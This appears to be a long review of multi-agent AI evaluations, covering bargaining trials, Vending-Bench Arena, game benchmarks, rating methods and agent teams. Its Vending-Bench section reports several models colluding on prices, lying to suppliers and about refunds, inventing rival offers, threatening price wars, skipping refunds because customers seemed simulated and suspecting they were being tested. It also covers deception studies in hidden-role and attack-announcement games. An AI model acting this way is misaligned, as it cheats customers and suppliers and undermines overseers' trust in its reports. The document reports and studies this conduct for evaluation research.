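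Anthropic tested agent bargaining with real goods in Project Deal (2026). Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. In parallel versions of the market, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus got better deals, but those with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Telling an agent how to bargain made little difference to the prices. The participants were colleagues selling inexpensive things, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would treat strangers in larger deals.

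*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled study in which models negotiated as both buyers and sellers of consumer products. Results differed significantly between models. Some losses came from mistakes rather than from being outbargained, as agents sometimes spent more than their user's budget or accepted unreasonable prices. A stronger model can therefore protect its user partly by avoiding such mistakes.

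Greater general ability doesn't guarantee better deals. Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's evaluations, according to the newer model's *System Card* (2026). But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a simulated vending machine business, Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Bargaining skill seems to depend on specific training as well as general ability.

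### Who lies, and whether anyone notices

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, a player with a secret role has to deceive the others to win, so a lie doesn't by itself show that a model is inclined to be dishonest elsewhere. These games are more useful for comparing how well a model deceives with how well it detects deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made this comparison for 18 models in *Among Us*, named after a video game in which impostors sabotage a spaceship's crew. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

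A game in which players can succeed without lying gives better evidence of when models choose to lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 copies of GPT-5-mini in a network where each could see and attack about five neighbours. The agents built up industry and military strength, which wore down a shared biosphere. An attacker with more military strength than its target could seize some of the target's industry. Everyone lost if the biosphere ran out, but if it lasted, the agents could survive all 40 rounds together. The researchers misled the agents by telling them that green energy could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

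In most versions, each agent announced whom it would attack in the next round, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did and counted every mismatch as a lie. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when agents were not told that lying was allowed, and 65% when they were.

Most false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack but didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the named target. Permission to lie raised the share of diversions from 17% to 34%. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of announcements.

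The 44% figure probably overstates deliberate lying. Other agents moved between an announcement and the action it described, so an agent might sensibly change its plan after finding its target stronger than before. The 21-point increase is better evidence of deception, since permission to lie gives an agent no new reason to revise an honest plan. The study used only one small model, so other models may lie more or less often.

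In some runs, Bhandary and colleagues gave each agent a record of how truthful its neighbours had been. The overall rate of lying barely changed, but agents broke promises of peace less often, and the share of runs that ended with the biosphere exhausted fell from 13% to zero. The agents could thus respond to a history of lying compiled for them. This is easier than recognising a false announcement unaided, which the study did not measure. The researchers also cite Curvo (2025), which suggests that models' skill at deception may grow faster than their skill at detecting it.

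Announcements didn't make the agents more peaceful, either. Attacks rose slightly, from 303 per run without announcements to 334 with them, and the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. But fewer runs ended with the biosphere exhausted, and more of it remained at the end. Communication seems to have changed whom the agents attacked more than how often they attacked.

### Vending-Bench Arena

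Vending-Bench Arena tests many of these skills in one long simulation. It extends Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player test in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Its score is its bank balance at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site.

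In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The agents can email one another, trade goods, transfer money and report rivals for unfair behaviour. They know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results from September, when the three models each played six times alone and four times against one another:

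| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three models earned less when they had competitors. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, but the gap between the other two is too small to rank them after so few games. An Arena score also depends on who else is playing, so GPT-6 Sol's higher balance in September doesn't by itself show that it plays better than GPT-5.6 Sol did in July.

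Several Claude models behaved badly in pursuit of profit. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel with its rivals in February 2026. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic attributes part of this conduct to training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which it found had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed that training for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and reports that the new model did not show the same misaligned behaviour in Vending-Bench. Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. At maximum reasoning effort, its balance in the single-player test was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

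After Anthropic removed the training, Andon Labs found no more of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. Anderson's claim that the lying, cartels, threats and refused refunds disappeared is therefore too strong. In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether its rivals might report it for collusion, then agreed to a deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it refused to collude, the risk of punishment seemed to matter more than ethical objections.

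The explanation is plausible, since training that rewards hard bargaining and suspicion of other agents could also teach a model to treat them as targets. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from removing this training. It also can't show that bargaining skill requires dishonesty. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model's conduct ethical. Anderson warns that using another model to penalise bad conduct might not be enough, because training may only teach agents to better hide conduct that still earns a high reward.

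Some of the behaviour returned in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in June in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It finished last, even though it also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies and told a supplier about a cheaper rival offer that didn't exist.

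Claude Opus 5, tested in July, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over those games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

By September, Opus 5.5 had stopped colluding but still lied. Andon Labs counted about thirty times when it considered collusion and rejected it. But in one solo run, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for each soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. This is the false-offer tactic from the bicycle example. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, so these cases aren't memory errors.

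Other developers' models lied too. Grok 4.7 deceived suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that the testers had seen lie to suppliers. Lies sometimes won a better price, but GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned the highest single-player balance in the September results, $15,515.

The agents' behavior is harder to interpret because they know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real, and a model might treat real customers better. Suspecting a test can also hurt performance. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth in the single-player test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recalled details from a paper about the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints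 were part of the test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

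## What the benchmarks measure and how far to trust them

A model that excels at one game may be mediocre at another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at chess and Werewolf, came eighth of ten at poker. A single score for "strategic reasoning" therefore means little unless the reader knows the game, the opponents and the scoring rule behind it.

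### From small games to open contests

GTBench, from 2024, was an early attempt to cover many kinds of game. Its ten games include Connect-4, Nim, Liar's Dice and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the models of the time failed at games without chance or hidden information but were competitive at games involving luck. Luck may explain part of that difference, since it sometimes lets a weaker player win.

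TMGBench, from the same year, covers the two-player games in which each player has two actions. If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the names of either player's actions doesn't change the game, which leaves 576/4 = 144 different games. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) credits this approach with extending tests to more types of game.

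*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines single-player planning puzzles with board games, Hanabi and Diplomacy. In its Connect Four results, the choice of score matters a lot because one weak move can lose the game. OpenAI's o1 picked one of a solver program's three best moves 83% of the time but never managed a draw against the solver.

*VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented ten games as images to 15 models. To find which step fails, it separately tested how well they recognised what was on the screen, predicted the other players' next actions, and played. Every model recognised at least two thirds of the elements. The best predictor, o3, was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 23% for random guessing. The best playing score was 31.4, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a reference oracle player gets 100. On that scale, o3's prediction accuracy would be about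 31, so models had about as much room to improve at predicting others as at choosing their own moves.

Other benchmarks put more weight on conversation. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), who analysed their own competition in *MindGames*, report that MultiAgentBench scores agents by the milestones they reach and that the Concordia contest rated agents across mixed-motive scenarios. *M3-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) graded agents' messages and stated reasoning as well as their moves.

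| Benchmark | Year | Games | Players | Messages | Score | Main skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTBench | 2024 | Ten board, card and bargaining games | 2 | Few | Results against an opponent | Basic strategic play |
| TMGBench | 2024 | 144 matrix games | 2 | None | Accuracy | Working out a move from payoffs |
| SPIN-Bench | 2025 | Puzzles, board games, Hanabi, Diplomacy | 1–7 | Diplomacy only | Accuracy, comparison with a solver, game scores | Planning ahead |
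| MultiAgentBench | 2025 | Team tasks and contests | Several | Yes | Milestones reached | Working together and competing |
| Concordia contest | 2025 | Mixed-motive scenarios | Several | Yes | Skill rating | Cooperating in new situations |
| VS-Bench | 2026 | Ten games shown as images | Mostly 2 | None | Recognition, prediction and playing scores | Seeing, predicting and deciding, each on its own |
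| M3-Bench | 2026 | 24 games, mostly mixed-motive | 2–9 | With and without | Grades for actions, reasoning and messages | Consistency of words and actions |
| MindGames | 2026 | Blotto, prisoner's dilemma, Codenames, Mafia | 2–6 | In three games | TrueSkill rating | Predicting, cooperating and deceiving |
| Game Arena | 2026 | Chess, poker, Werewolf | 2 or 8 | Werewolf only | A separate rating for each game | Calculating, bluffing and deceiving |

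### Why a score depends on the opponents

Unlike an answer on a mathematics exam, a move in a game is good or bad depending on how the other players respond, so the same agent can score high against one set of opponents and low against another. In CoopEval, Qwen3-30B dropped from second-best earner to second-worst as the mix of agents around it changed.

Game Arena's poker results show the same problem. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and every deal came up twice with the seats swapped, which removed much of the luck. Grok 4 finished third of ten, winning 27 minimum bets per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It owed its place to large wins over weak players, above all GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Grok 4 might have ranked lower if GPT-5 mini had not played. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it beat Gemini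 3 Pro in 65% of their matches. GPT-5.2's first place is the most reliable result in this ranking, because it had the advantage over every opponent.

Scores against a fixed opponent can be used to compare agents only if the opponent is about as strong as they are. Yao, Wang and colleagues found that neither o1 nor the weaker o1-mini drew any Connect Four games against a solver, so those results could not distinguish the two models.

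### Turning results into a rating

Contests usually condense their results into one number per agent. MindGames used TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft researchers developed for online games. It gives each agent an estimated skill, *μ*, and the uncertainty of that estimate, *σ*. Every agent starts with *μ* = 25 and *σ* = 25/3, or about 8.3.

TrueSkill assumes that an agent's performance in any one game is its skill plus random noise of size *β*, usually 25/6, and that the better performance wins. For two players, it first combines all the sources of uncertainty and works out how far ahead player 1 was expected to be:

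*c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²* and *t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c*

If player 1 wins, the estimates change as follows:

*μ₁ rises by (σ₁²/c) · v(t)* and *μ₂ falls by (σ₂²/c) · v(t)*

Here *v(t)* measures how surprising the result is. It is close to zero when a strong favourite wins and large when an outsider wins. Finally, both uncertainties shrink, because the game has provided information.

When two newcomers play each other, the winner's rating rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. Later changes are smaller. If an agent rated 35 beats one rated 20 when both uncertainties are 2, it gains only 0.02 points. If it loses, it drops 1.6 points. For games with more than two players, TrueSkill uses the finishing order and treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances.

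A single score per agent cannot show that A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. In that case, each agent wins half its games. If someone enters two more copies of C, B wins three quarters of its games and A wins a quarter, although neither plays any differently. Near-copies are common in contests between LLM agents. In MindGames, 76 teams submitted 944 agents, about 12 per team.

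Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, devised a rating that copies cannot shift. Earlier ratings with this property covered only two-player zero-sum contests, whereas theirs allows any number of players and any mix of interests. It treats the contest itself as a game in which each seat at the table chooses an entrant to play for it. A coordinator picks combinations of entrants at random, with probabilities *σ(a)* (a different use of the letter from TrueSkill's). The system is in equilibrium if no seat would gain, on average, by ignoring the coordinator and always using the same entrant. An entrant's rating is the average change in payoff for a seat *p* that does so:

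*r(a′) = Σ σ(a) · [G(a′, a₋ₚ) − G(a)]*

where *G* is the seat's payoff and *a₋ₚ* is the choice of entrants in the other seats. At an equilibrium, no rating is above zero. Because a game can have many equilibria, the method looks for the one that makes the highest rating as low as possible. It fixes the ratings at that limit and repeats the search for the rest. A copy only adds a condition that was already there, so the ratings stay the same.

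This solves the problem of copies but doesn't settle what counts as playing well. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, always defecting gets a deviation rating of 0 and always cooperating gets −1. A contest meant to reward cooperation would have to build that reward into its payoffs or also report the group's total payoff.

The choice of rating method sometimes makes little difference to the ranking. In Game Arena's Werewolf tournament, Elo (the rating system used in chess), two voting methods and a game-theoretic rating all put the eight models in the same order. The full set of 31,472 games contained no cycles, such as model A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but samples of 1,000 games contained two on average. Cycles in small tournaments may therefore be noise.

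### MindGames and the value of not making mistakes

Wang and colleagues ran MindGames as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The agents played 29,571 games in two stages, an open one for development and a final one with frozen entries. One division admitted only open-weight models with fewer than about 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit. There were four games:

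- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. They repeat this over several rounds.
- In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players chat and then choose whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent.
- In Codenames, two teams of two compete. One member gives a single-word clue, and the other has to guess which words on the board it refers to.
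- In Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf, two of the six players are secretly mafia members, and the others try to vote them out.

Agents often made illegal moves, such as a Codenames clue that gave away a hidden word or, in Mafia, an attempt to protect a player who was already out. The consequences varied from game to game, and so did the value of the rankings:

| Game | Games with an error, first stage | Games with an error, final stage | After an illegal move | What the ranking reflects |
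|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | The software substitutes "cooperate" | Mostly strategy |
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | One retry, then forfeit | Mostly strategy |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | Immediate loss | Strategy and avoiding errors |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | Correction or one retry, then forfeit | Mostly surviving others' errors |

An agent can rank well above a better strategist by making fewer illegal moves. Suppose one agent never makes an illegal move, and its opponents' illegal moves end 40% of its games. If it wins half of the remaining games, it wins 40% + 60% × 0.5 = 70% overall. A second agent wins 60% of the games that run to the end, but it forfeits 30% of its games through its own illegal moves. Opponents' illegal moves end 40% of the rest, so it wins 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 53%.

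The Mafia results are similar. The top agent in the small-model division, from the team RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 final-stage games, while other players made errors in 129. An opponent's fatal error ended 61 of the games. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, so the players had hardly begun to deceive one another or detect deception. In Codenames, the team In2AI forfeited 4 of its 69 games, and its opponents forfeited 34.

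Wang and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a high rank shows that an agent can withstand other agents' failures rather than that it plays well when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game stops before half its expected length. They also recommend reporting results from error-free games separately, along with how often each agent and its opponents forfeited.

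By this standard, the rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma are the most reliable. But the zero error rate in the prisoner's dilemma is partly artificial, since the software replaced illegal moves. The scoring also changed the game, because the player with the most points received +1 and the others received −1. An agent lost with 30 points against an opponent's 31, but won with 20 against 19. The ranking therefore measures how well agents outscore one another and gives little evidence of how well they sustain cooperation.

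The leading systems all carefully controlled the moves they submitted and, in Mafia, what they remembered. In2AI used the same trained 8-billion-parameter model to win both divisions of the track that combined the other three games, finishing ahead of a system that prompted GPT-5. Its training checked every move for legality, traced wins and losses back to the moves responsible, and left out moves whose consequences never became visible. STARS came second among the small models without any training, by having its model write code that calculated legal troop allocations and filtered out dangerous clues. Several strong Mafia agents kept an explicit record of the state of the game or separated private reasoning from public speech to avoid revealing their roles by accident.

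Adding components to an agent could also make it play worse. When one team added a memory and deduction layer to an untrained model, its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, its win rate with the same layer was 45%. Some training also taught narrow strategies. RLGaming reported that its agents overfitted to particular Blotto allocations and drifted into constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

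Wang and colleagues froze seven leading entries as reference opponents for later agents. Each new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating changes. This makes results comparable over time, though a developer could train an agent specifically to beat those seven.

### Grading what agents think and say

Outcomes can also mislead when every move is legal. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. Its first nine moves alone would have made it look trustworthy. But the self-interest in its written reasoning, scored from 0 to 100, rose from an average of 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly, but the commitments in them grew weaker.

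M3-Bench gives separate grades for moves, stated reasoning and messages in each game. Fixed rules grade the moves, and a judge model grades the other two. Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, from a one-round prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. Models built for reasoning tended to score well on reasoning and badly on communication. On the hardest games, GPT-5 Pro scored 92 for reasoning and 67 for communication, and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94 and 58. People often earned lower grades for their moves than the best models did, but people's three grades were closer together.

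The main difficulty is that a model's written reasons may not be what drives its choice. Earlier research has found that models sometimes give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. Xie and colleagues accept this and say they measure only the quality and consistency of *stated* reasoning. They argue that a mismatch is still worth knowing about, since a model that states a cooperative intention and then defects deserves attention whatever the cause. That is a fair reason to use the reasoning as a warning sign, but the absence of warning signs doesn't show that a model will cooperate. One episode also cannot show how reliably rising self-interest predicts betrayal.

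Consistency is measured by the spread of the three grades, so an agent with three similar grades counts as consistent even if its words and actions don't match. Part of the communication grade does compare promises with actions.

Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and a contestant. Xie and colleagues found that it agreed strongly with human raters, and they detected no significant favouritism towards any developer. Another judge model reproduced the main pattern. The entries labelled Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, with different settings, and the entry labelled Grok 4.1 ran a model listed as Grok 4. The results are therefore better evidence for the general gap between reasoning and communication than for the rank of any named model.

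### Familiar games, changing rules and older models

Zhang and Sarkar's objection that famous games appear in the training data applies to most of these benchmarks. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that models playing chess kept choosing the Sicilian Defence, a standard opening. When the researchers started games from 20 popular openings instead, the models' ranking hardly changed. This rules out dependence on one favourite opening, but a model could have memorised all 20. The illegal moves are more revealing, because weaker models often needed more than five retries per game and only about 10–20% of those retries came in the first half, where standard openings help. Published game records can also end up in the training data of later models.

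Benchmarks that use the same game may set different tasks. In chess, SPIN-Bench lists the legal moves and allows up to ten retries, while Game Arena gives no list and allows three. A model that loses track of its pieces could therefore keep playing in SPIN-Bench but forfeit in Game Arena. Game Arena's poker prompt also tells models to maximize their expected winnings and exploit an opponent's habits, so the results don't show whether a model would do so unprompted. Xie and colleagues found that scores stayed highly correlated when they paraphrased their prompts. That suggests the ranking is stable, but every model's score could still have shifted by a similar amount.

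The results also age quickly. SPIN-Bench's leading model was o1, VS-Bench's best predictor was o3, and Game Arena's tournaments used models available in February 2026. Newer models may have closed many of the gaps these papers report, and a test with fixed answers stops being useful once most models get them right. Games between models avoid this problem because the opponents improve as well, but the ratings only compare models with each other. Game Arena sets its weakest chess model at 0, so if every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same. Matches against the chess program Stockfish provide only a rough outside reference.

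The largest gap is between these games and real work. A matrix game gives an agent its options and payoffs, but a purchasing agent has to discover its options, judge whose interests matter, and cope when its user changes the instructions halfway through. A purchasing agent can also usually correct an invalid order, whereas an illegal clue in Codenames loses the game. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that games simplify social life, but defend their use because failures are easier to trace to a bad move, a wrong prediction or a poor message. Long simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena and tests of shared work such as MAMUBench are closer to deployment, but failures in them are harder to explain.

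### What developers report

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent testing in system cards: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anderson argues that testing one agent at a time might reveal a harmful tendency but cannot show how that tendency would develop in a group. For example, a group can fail to accept human correction even when each agent in it accepts correction individually.

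Developers do study groups of agents outside their system cards. Anthropic published its experiments with coding agents and sellers separately in the same month, and Google helped build Game Arena. But publishing a separate study doesn't commit a company to repeating the test on each new model before release. Vending-Bench Arena can expose collusion and deception, but its agents are business rivals, so it provides little evidence of whether a new model can work well with teammates.

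## Dividing shared work among agents

Outside games, people mostly use groups of agents to get a large job done faster or better. A team can work faster than one agent only on parts of the job that don't have to wait for one another. Computer scientists express this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest has to happen in order, the largest possible speed-up is

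*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)*

Suppose a program takes one agent ten hours, with nine spent on independent modules and one on steps that must be done in order. Five agents can split the modules and finish them in 9/5 = 1.8 hours, so the whole program takes them 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. If only two of the ten hours can be split, five agents still need 8.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2.

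The law leaves out the time agents spend talking and resolving conflicts. If every agent talks to every other, a team of *n* has *n(n − 1)/2* channels, or 10 for five agents and 3,160 for eighty.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had 20 programming subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 of them were independent, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the parallel jobs sped up most and the serial ones barely sped up. On the serial jobs, these teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and were 1.13 times as fast.

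Teams that divided the work themselves did worse than teams with assigned subtasks. Their median speed-up was 0.88, which is slower than one agent, compared with 1.36, and their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work, and started on functions before the code they relied on existed. The advantage of letting agents choose their own subtasks was that fast agents could pick up work from slow ones.

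### One agent or several at equal cost

A team may score higher than one agent because it does more computing. To control for this, Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and five team designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while it reasons. It tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions that require combining several facts.

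With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, a chain of agents that passed results along averaged 37.9%, and a pair of debating agents averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the debating pair averaged 42.0%, close to the single agent's 42.6%. Teams clearly led only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either a single agent or a team to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the message one team member writes for the next. Because *M* is made from *C*,

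*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

where *I* is mutual information, as in Riedl's test. A summary can omit the deciding fact, but it cannot add one.

The theorem compares ideal readers, but real models use long or messy text imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single agent still outperformed the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that each run their own searches, since together they may collect facts that no single context contained.

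Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied agents that do use tools. They compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models:

| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
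|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news about its regulators and a third looked at its operations. But to craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent must look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft, in that order. Teams gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although a single lookup provides the recipe and every agent can already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

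Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is sensible because a strong agent leaves less to improve, but their own results don't follow the rule closely. One team design gained a little on the office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and a team with an orchestrator lost 19% on the command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The researchers also matched the maximum number of steps but not token use, and they estimated that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent for the same performance.

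A single agent is harder to beat if it answers a question several times and submits its most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically designed teams consistently scored below this method while costing up to ten times as much. *PACE* (2026) pooled 360 comparisons between teams and single agents that sampled several answers. The teams scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average and scored higher in 24% of comparisons. Leaving out one large study narrowed the average gap to 3.8 points.

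### Where teams are worth the cost

These averages include many teams for which there was no good reason to use more than one agent. *PACE* itself lists a specially engineered workflow with built-in checks that scored 96.5%, compared with 57% for five samples from a single agent.

Teams also make better use of very large computing budgets on some problems. *WybeCoder* (2026) had GPT-5 write programs and prove them correct. One system split each problem into subgoals and shared progress between them. It kept benefiting from more model calls until about 1,200, after which starting a separate attempt worked better. For agents working in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls. A proof checker probably helps because it can confirm that each piece is right before another agent builds on it.

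On larger software projects the benefit depends on the model. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications, either alone or as a lead with up to five subagents at once. Each entry gives the share of tests passed, the average cost per application and the median time:

| Model and reasoning effort | Alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
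| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

Only GPT-6 Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. The same money could have been spent on more reasoning by a single agent. A straight line between GPT-6 Sol's two solo results gives about 83.5% at the team's cost of $3.07, which is roughly what the team scored. But the team finished in less than a third of the time the solo agent took at maximum effort.

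The two lead agents organised the work differently. GPT-6 Sol assigned parts of the application within minutes, and its subagents worked in parallel. Claude Opus 5.5 usually wrote down how the parts would fit together first, then started builder and tester subagents in successive batches. As a result, its teams took longer than a single agent. Most of the extra cost came from subagents rereading the specification and their own notes at every model call.

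Some of the most ambitious AI projects now rely on many agents. OpenAI, for example, used a large number of them for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, though a single agent with the same budget might also have succeeded. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that simulated consultancies and software teams staffed by agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

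### Searching for security flaws

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, because missing a flaw in one file doesn't affect the search in another. In August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and 15 open-source projects to search. Each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

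With Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Anthropic also assigned parts of the code to independent agents running the same model, which found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

The swarm found 12.7 times as many flaws as the independent agents and used 4.2 times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. However, it also searched more widely. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Dividing all 27 million of the swarm's tokens by only the flaws it found in the core code gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. Anthropic considers these figures comparable, and because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

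Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the much smaller search found. Together, the two methods found 275 different flaws.

The agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to prevail in future. The experiment can't yet confirm that because, unlike the independent agents, the swarm could both communicate and choose where to search. Testing a group of agents that could choose where to search but had no forum would separate the two effects. The model also mattered a great deal, as a swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

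### Building one game together

Agents writing a single program can't ignore one another so easily. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and they proposed changes to the code as pull requests. Other code may change while a pull request is waiting, so one that fitted the program when an agent wrote it may conflict with it an hour later.

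Anthropic measured two things. The merged share is the fraction of pull requests that had become part of the main program by the end. Code sharing measures how much an agent works on files that others also write. If an agent wrote a fraction *s* of a file, the file's sharing score is 1 − *s*, and the agent's overall score is the average over its files, weighted by *s*. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores

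*(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18*

An agent that works only on its own files scores zero. Both measures are necessary because agents that never edit the same code can still merge everything.

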